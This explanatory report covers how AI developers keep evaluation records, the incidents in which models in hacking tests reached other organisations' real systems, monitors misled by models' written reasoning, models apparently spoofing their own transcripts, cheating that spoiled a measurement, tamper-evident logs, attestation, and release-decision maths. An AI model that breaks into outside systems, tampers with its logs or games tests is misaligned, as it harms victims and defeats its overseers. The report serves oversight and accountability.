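A dishonest developer could leave the first 59 runs out of the log. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the log with the computing bill. If the log lists only the other 59 runs, and runs cost $120 on average, the bill should be about $7,100, so a bill for $14,200 would need explaining.

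### Anthropic's search for its own misconfigured runs

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its hacking tests had been running with internet access by mistake. The test environments came from an outside partner, Irregular, and neither company had known about the fault. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. In a few runs, models got into the real systems of other organisations.

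Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January.

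Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first stage flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs.

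Better records would have made most of this searching unnecessary. A field recording internet access would have helped, but only if software had filled it in by trying to connect to an outside address. If staff had copied it from the test plan, it would have repeated the prompt's mistake. That connection test could have exposed the fault in January, before the first known incident. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the network configuration before every hacking evaluation.

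If staff had had a complete list of runs in July, showing who built each environment, they could have pulled up every run from the faulty environments and probably wouldn't have missed the fourth incident. Network logs, which record each connection a computer makes, would also have been more direct evidence than web addresses in a transcript. Anthropic agrees that closer review of network logs or transcripts could have helped.

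Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample was unlikely to be enough, since a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs.

The company also says it "generally" stores transcripts of benchmark evaluations. If it didn't store some, a scan of 481 million transcripts can't rule out an incident in the missing ones.

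Complete transcripts can still mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included and about 50% without it. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Records should therefore keep reasoning and actions separate, so that reviewers can also judge the actions alone.

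Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it said the models had apparently acted as they did because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

A model may also be able to tamper with its own transcript. METR judged 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident to be spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Software that the model can't reach should write the log.

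### Reporting formats

A full record is usually too long and too sensitive to publish, so most readers will see a summary. The table compares three recent formats.

| Format | Best use | Plan fixed beforehand | Abandoned work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list, May 2026 | Explaining one result | Not on the list | Not on the list | Misses selective reporting |
| Evaluation Cards, June 2026 | Comparing published results | Optional link | Left to other records | Depends on what evaluators publish |
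| International Network's guide, July 2026 | Running tests and keeping logs | Recommended | Discarded settings and debugging runs | Leaves out agent, safeguard and alignment tests |

Model M's developer could truthfully fill in every item on OpenAI's list for its second set of 59 runs without mentioning the first set.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers published results and shows readers what information is missing, without grading anyone. The tool covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was blank for every benchmark.

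Developers supplied fewer details than outsiders. In 180 cases where both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers supplied none. The tool collects its data automatically, so it may have missed some details published elsewhere. Developers may also keep records that they don't publish, but readers can't check those.

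The International Network's guide is the most useful of the three for record-keeping. It recommends storing full logs of the model's work and the grader's, along with the code version and the settings that evaluators tried and rejected. But it focuses on automated tests with questions and graded answers, and doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It suggests that many of the practices also apply to tests of AI agents, which raise further problems.

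A team running a hacking evaluation could use the network's guide to keep its records and OpenAI's list to write its report. It should also add a link to the original plan, the number of runs the team started, and the name of whoever approved the conclusion.

### Publishing corrections

On 24 November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The card had said that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. In fact, Anthropic had combined the public training and test sets, reshuffled them, and trained on the result.

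The company also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. This mattered because training on the test puzzles could have inflated the earlier scores.

The correction is easy to find because a change log on the card's second page gives the date, the mistake, the correct information and the page affected. The log also lists minor changes, even corrected typos, so readers don't have to wonder which changes the company chose to mention. But it doesn't include the old chart. Developers should keep earlier versions available so that readers can see how much a correction changed.

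Developers should document a changed conclusion the same way they would a changed number. Anthropic explained in its September post why it had revised its July account of the incidents, and the next day it added a dated note correcting two smaller details. A developer that revises a conclusion should also add a note to the original post, since some readers will find only that one.

Outside reviewers can keep a similar record of changes a developer requested. Jurkovic and colleagues say at the start of their review that METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, after feedback from Anthropic.

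### Showing that nobody altered the record

A change log works only if the developer records changes honestly. Cryptography can make some dishonest changes detectable. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character digest for a file of any length. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest.

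A team could use digests like this:

1. Before the test, it adds a long random string to its plan, computes the digest and publishes only that. The plan stays secret, and the random string stops anyone from identifying it by guessing likely plans.
2. After the test, it gives reviewers the plan. They compute the digest themselves and compare. If someone has raised the number of successes allowed from zero to five, the digests won't match.
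3. During the test, software adds each run to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits. In the prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry's digest also covers the previous digest:

   digest 41 = hash(entry 41 + digest 40)

If someone edits or deletes run 41, the chain of digests no longer matches, and a checking program reports the location of the first mismatch. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robot security, explains that a chain alone can't stop someone from replacing the entire log with a new one, so the team regularly signs the latest digest or deposits it with an outside service.

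If the team deposits a digest every night, someone who gets an unwelcome result at noon has until that night to rewrite the day's runs. For a test that could decide a release, the team should deposit a digest after every run.

Publishing a digest doesn't prove that a team had only one plan, because it could publish digests of ten plans and later reveal whichever one suits the results. The team should therefore use a public registry that lists all its plans, and explain any it didn't follow.

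### Attested runs

A log can identify the wrong model even if no one has altered it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team tests, which examine a model's behaviour, cannot verify that a company is serving the expected version. Attestation is a way for hardware to provide evidence of which software it ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that runs evaluations in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks and test code. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement linking the score to the digests of the model, code and tasks. The statement goes into a public log. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and customers can later check that they are using the model that was tested.

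The prototype was slow and expensive. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, so a hacking attempt that used 50 million tokens would take about ten months. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using suitable graphics chips could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price.

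The technology has since improved. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first test of a company's frontier-class model on a private benchmark with cryptographic protection for both sides. The test took a lot of coordination between the people involved, and the method still has to be extended to the large groups of machines that the biggest models need.

Attestation doesn't remove the need for trust, because everyone still has to trust the hardware maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. An outside body should therefore check the signatures and keep the public log. Even then, the team could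 have run the same test on another machine and discarded the result.

Proving that a record is authentic doesn't show that the test was good. If Model M's harness was so bad that no model could have broken into a network with it, attestation would prove only that Model M failed 59 times with that harness. Signing Anthropic's prompts would have proved that nobody had altered them, but the statement about internet access would still have been false.

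### Costs, privacy and leaks

Storing transcripts costs little. Fifty million tokens of plain text take up about 200 megabytes, so 600 runs of that length would fit on a cheap portable drive. Reading the transcripts is much more expensive. If an AI reviewer costs $1 per million tokens, reading all 600 once would cost $30,000.

Critics argue that evaluators should spend this money on more tasks or more runs, especially since AI reviewers make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a small set of transcripts closely reveals more than additional runs would. This seems right when nobody has read any transcripts, as the faulty airline tasks show, but the benefit must shrink once reviewers stop finding new problems. Reading would also cost less if teams could share methods and software. Because the field still has no standard approach, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) offer a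 procedure with example code in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish everything. Replayed traffic can contain users' personal information, and transcripts of a security incident can expose its victims. In July, Anthropic said it could release only one lightly redacted transcript for now, to protect the affected organisations. Published transcripts would also give future models the tasks and their solutions, and transcripts from biology tests could help someone make a weapon.

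Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from the transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. The developer could still publish the digests, the settings, and how many runs it started, excluded and reported. If it computes a separate digest for each message in a transcript, it can black out a sensitive message and reviewers can still check the rest.

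The developer also has to decide how long to keep the records. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that deleted transcripts after six months would no longer have had the evidence. Developers sometimes justify a judgement about a new model by comparing that model with an older one, so they should keep the older model's records for at least as long as they rely on the comparison.

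The International Network does not specify what evaluators with little money should do first. A dated plan and a numbered list of every run are a good start. They cost almost nothing, and the reviewer of Model M needed little else to find that half the runs were missing from the report.

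## Using the results in a release decision

Suppose a developer has tested a model for a dangerous capability, found no sign of it, and checked the result in all the ways described so far. The model may still have the capability, because no test catches everything. Whoever decides on the release needs to know how likely that is, and what to do if the risk is too high.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

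The probability that a model has a capability, given a test result, depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test (the prior), how often the test misses it, and how often the test gives a false alarm. Suppose the prior was 20%, the test misses the capability 30% of the time, and it gives false alarms 5% of the time. All figures in this example are invented.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. The capability is present in 200 of them, and the test misses 60 of those. The other 800 lack it, and the test correctly clears 760. So there are 820 clean results, of which 60 are wrong, and a clean result leaves a 7.3% chance that the capability is present. As a formula:

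chance after a clean result = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The table shows what a clean result leaves for other priors and miss rates, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%.

| Miss rate | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 7.3% | 24% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 13.6% | 39% |

If a test has a miss rate of 60%, a clean result lowers a 20% chance that the model has the problem only to 13.6%, so the developer has learned very little. The false-alarm rate hardly affects how much a clean result lowers that chance. With a miss rate of 30%, the chance after a clean result is 7.3% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 8.6% if it is 20%.

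A second clean test can help a lot, but only if it would fail for different reasons. Two clean tests with independent errors leave a 2.4% chance that the model has the capability. If the second test misses the capability whenever the first one does, and gives the same false alarms, the chance stays at 7.3%. If half of each test's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same weak harness, the chance is about 4.7%. A developer that can run only one more test should therefore change whatever most likely made the first one miss, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving the work to a team with its own harness.

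### Where real estimates could come from

A team can estimate the miss rate by running its test on models known to have the capability, such as the password-locked models from the elicitation experiments. If the test catches all 20 models it is tried on, the miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean result would then leave a 3.5% chance that the model being evaluated has the capability. The real miss rate may be even higher if that model hides its ability better than the locked ones do. The team can estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on models clearly too weak to do the dangerous work.

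The prior is more a matter of judgement. It can draw on the previous model's results, the trend across models, and related benchmarks that the test doesn't include. People who want to release the model may be tempted to choose a low prior, so it makes sense to have several people outside the release team write down their estimates before they see the result. If their estimates range from 5% to 50% and the miss rate is 30%, the probabilities after a clean result still range from 1.6% to 24%. The developer should report that the test hasn't settled the disagreement.

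Nobody can give a useful miss rate for harm that an AI system might cause on its own. Partly for this reason, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations are valuable but shouldn't be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

### When a small chance is small enough

Whether 7.3% is acceptable depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a model with the capability would cause $1 billion of damage on average, and extra safeguards costing $20 million would prevent all of it. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%.

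By this standard, the developer should add them after one clean test with a 30% miss rate (a 7.3% chance), and even after two independent ones (2.4%). It could leave them out after one clean test with a 5% miss rate (1.3%). The acceptable chance would be much lower for a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people, and probably lower than any current test could establish.

### Confidence in a whole safety case

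A test result usually supports only one step of a safety case, and the other steps can be wrong too. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in a whole safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. The people building the case first set out an argument in which each conclusion follows from the claims below it. Critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. Finally, the decision-maker considers whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

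The paper applies the method to a sketch of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of hacking. One part of the argument deals with new kinds of attack, which a developer can't test for in advance. It claims that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of such an attack, allowing one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. The claim's seven components are the three time limits, an assumption for each limit that the evidence for it is relevant, and an assumption that no time passes between the steps.

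If the components are independent, the developer can multiply its confidence in each. To be 95% sure of the seven-day claim, it must be about 99.3% sure of every component:

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.993

In an argument with seven steps, being 95% sure of each gives an overall confidence of 70% by multiplication. For the inability argument, which has six steps, the same calculation gives 74%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. Seven doubts of 5% make 35%, so the overall confidence is at least 65%, however the doubts are related.

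These calculations can be too pessimistic. The same people and budget may support several components, which would then tend to hold or fail together. Some arguments also include two independent reasons for the same claim, only one of which has to be right. Splitting a vague claim into three precise ones can also lower the calculated confidence, even though the argument has improved, because multiplication then includes more doubts.

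### Searching for defeaters

A defeater can contradict a claim directly. For example, attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for months before anyone notices, which is a good reason to doubt a company's claim that it would detect every new attack within a day. A defeater can also show that the evidence is poor, or that good evidence doesn't support the conclusion. For instance, a company that carried out a successful shutdown drill might still hesitate in a real emergency because a shutdown would cost it a lot of money.

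People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving others the job of finding its flaws. They suggest three rounds, with the team revising the argument after each:

1. The team imagines that the safety case has turned out to be wrong and asks what the most likely reason would be.
2. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who didn't help to write the case, look for further defeaters.
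3. Outside evaluators, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

An outside review of a missile-defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

When there are many defeaters, the team should start with those that are most likely to be right and easiest to investigate. Under Assurance 2.0, every claim that depends on a step challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported until the team has answered the defeater or accepted it as a minor remaining doubt, however probable anyone has judged the claim to be. This rule is strict, but it keeps the team from overlooking a flawed step because the overall probability is high.

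### Whether such numbers are false precision

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. In an earlier interview study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single value. The numbers that go into the calculation are often guesses, and multiplying seven guesses can produce a result that looks far more exact than any of them.

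The paper tries to make the guesses more reproducible by using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own for up to five rounds. The panel gave a 67% probability to the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and the estimate varied by only about 6 points over ten runs.

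That shows the method is repeatable, but not that 67% is right. Copies of one model probably share most of their errors, as two tests run with the same harness might. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's estimates were better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. But those questions had known answers, and there is no known answer to check the 67% against.

The critics are right about the final number, and Assurance 2.0's own creators warn against taking the absolute values seriously. But the exercise can still be useful for comparing two versions of an argument or finding its weakest step, neither of which requires exact probabilities. Instead of 7.3%, the developer in the earlier example could report "roughly 5 to 10%, if we are right about the prior and the miss rate" and say which assumption, if wrong, would change the decision.

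### What to do when a result fails a check

If reviewers find that a clean result came from a poor harness, or that the model suspected it was being tested, the developer has five main choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | The team can fix the fault | Repeating the test until the result is convenient |
| Narrow the claim | The result is still good for some users or uses | People treat it as the original claim |
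| Assume the capability is present and add safeguards | Good safeguards exist | The safeguards fail, or burden users for no reason |
| Delay the release | The release is hard to reverse, or no safeguard is good enough | The time passes without better evidence |
| Rely on other evidence | The evidence has different weaknesses | It turns out to share the same errors |

Retesting can mislead if the team leaves out the first result. With the numbers used earlier, an alarm raises the chance that the capability is present from 20% to 78%. If a second, independent test then comes back clean, the chance falls only to 53%. If the team reported only the second test, the chance would appear to be 7.3%. The team can set aside the alarm only if it finds a fault that explains it, such as a leaked answer.

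Limiting a safety claim to what was tested works only if the release is limited in the same way. A developer that tested a model without fine-tuning it could offer the model through its own service, but couldn't use that result to justify publishing the weights. Delaying the release also makes more sense for an open-weight model than for one the developer can switch off.

METR relied on other evidence when cheating made its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. This is reasonable if the other evidence would have looked different had the model been dangerous. A good example would be months of internal use in which the model never managed the work in question.

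### Treating a threshold as reached

The best-known precautionary decision is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it called ASL-3. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it added the safeguards while it kept studying the question. It applied the same reasoning to Mythos 5.1, which it said "may" have crossed CB-1.

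This approach was attractive because the available tests could not prove whether a model was safe or dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached the top of all the publicly described biology benchmarks, and that outsiders knew very little about the quality of most other tests.

Adding safeguards as a precaution changes what the developer has to prove. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer adds safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold, then judges whether they work well enough and the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose there is a 7.3% chance that the model has the capability and a 20% chance that attackers could get past the safeguards. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 1.5%. The developer no longer needs a very low miss rate on its capability test,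 but it does need good evidence for the 20% estimate.

Assuming the worst is a good policy when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. A company will find it much harder to do this for a higher threshold, where the required safeguards might delay a release by months or might not exist yet. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relied on a judgement that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. That judgement may well be correct, but a missed capability would do the most damage in cases like this.

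### Whether developers act on outside findings

An outside evaluator's warning can improve a release decision only if the developer responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such responses. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

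- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

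A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety wouldn't count.

Companies may have fixed some of these problems privately, or announced the fixes without mentioning the evaluator, so the 86% is not the share of warnings they ignored. They might have had good reasons to withhold details, since a detailed description of a fixed jailbreak can help people look for similar ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems remain unfixed, but if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the unfixed share of the 179 would be 43%.

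But the study does show that when an outside report describes a serious weakness and the developer publishes no response, the reader has no good evidence that the weakness is gone. Developers could help by listing each significant finding with their response, the date, and the result of a retest. They could delay publishing the details of a fix for security reasons and still confirm that there was one.

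The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and that just one case involved binding action. They compare this with practice in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes.

### What laws and commitments require

Europe and several American states now have rules on evaluations, but few of these rules require an outside check. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

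| Rule | Evaluations | Outside evaluators or auditors | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act requires tests of the most capable general-purpose models, including simulated attacks | The Code asks for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Act is. The Code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Must disclose any role, but no audit | Yes |
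| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No audit | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit | Yes, but the audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment | Companies hire an outside auditor | No |

The EU's Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. Under the Code, a developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

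The three state laws share the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature also originally passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date.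 There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, however (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company that has hired an auditor could still release a model in January before any audit is finished.

The Illinois law goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Each year, an independent auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any failures and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and keep the report for five years beyond the life of the model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor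 and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and later violations can cost up to $3 million each. A published report of a serious failure might worry a company more than the fine.

The audit also checks a company largely against its own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so it matters what the frameworks commit them to. If a framework relies on a test that misses a dangerous capability 60% of the time, and the company runs that test as promised, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

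Audit rules can also be too narrow to have much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have done little to change what employers do.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins. The trial would be more useful for release decisions if the auditor also chose one important test that found no problem and tried to estimate how often that test misses problems that exist.
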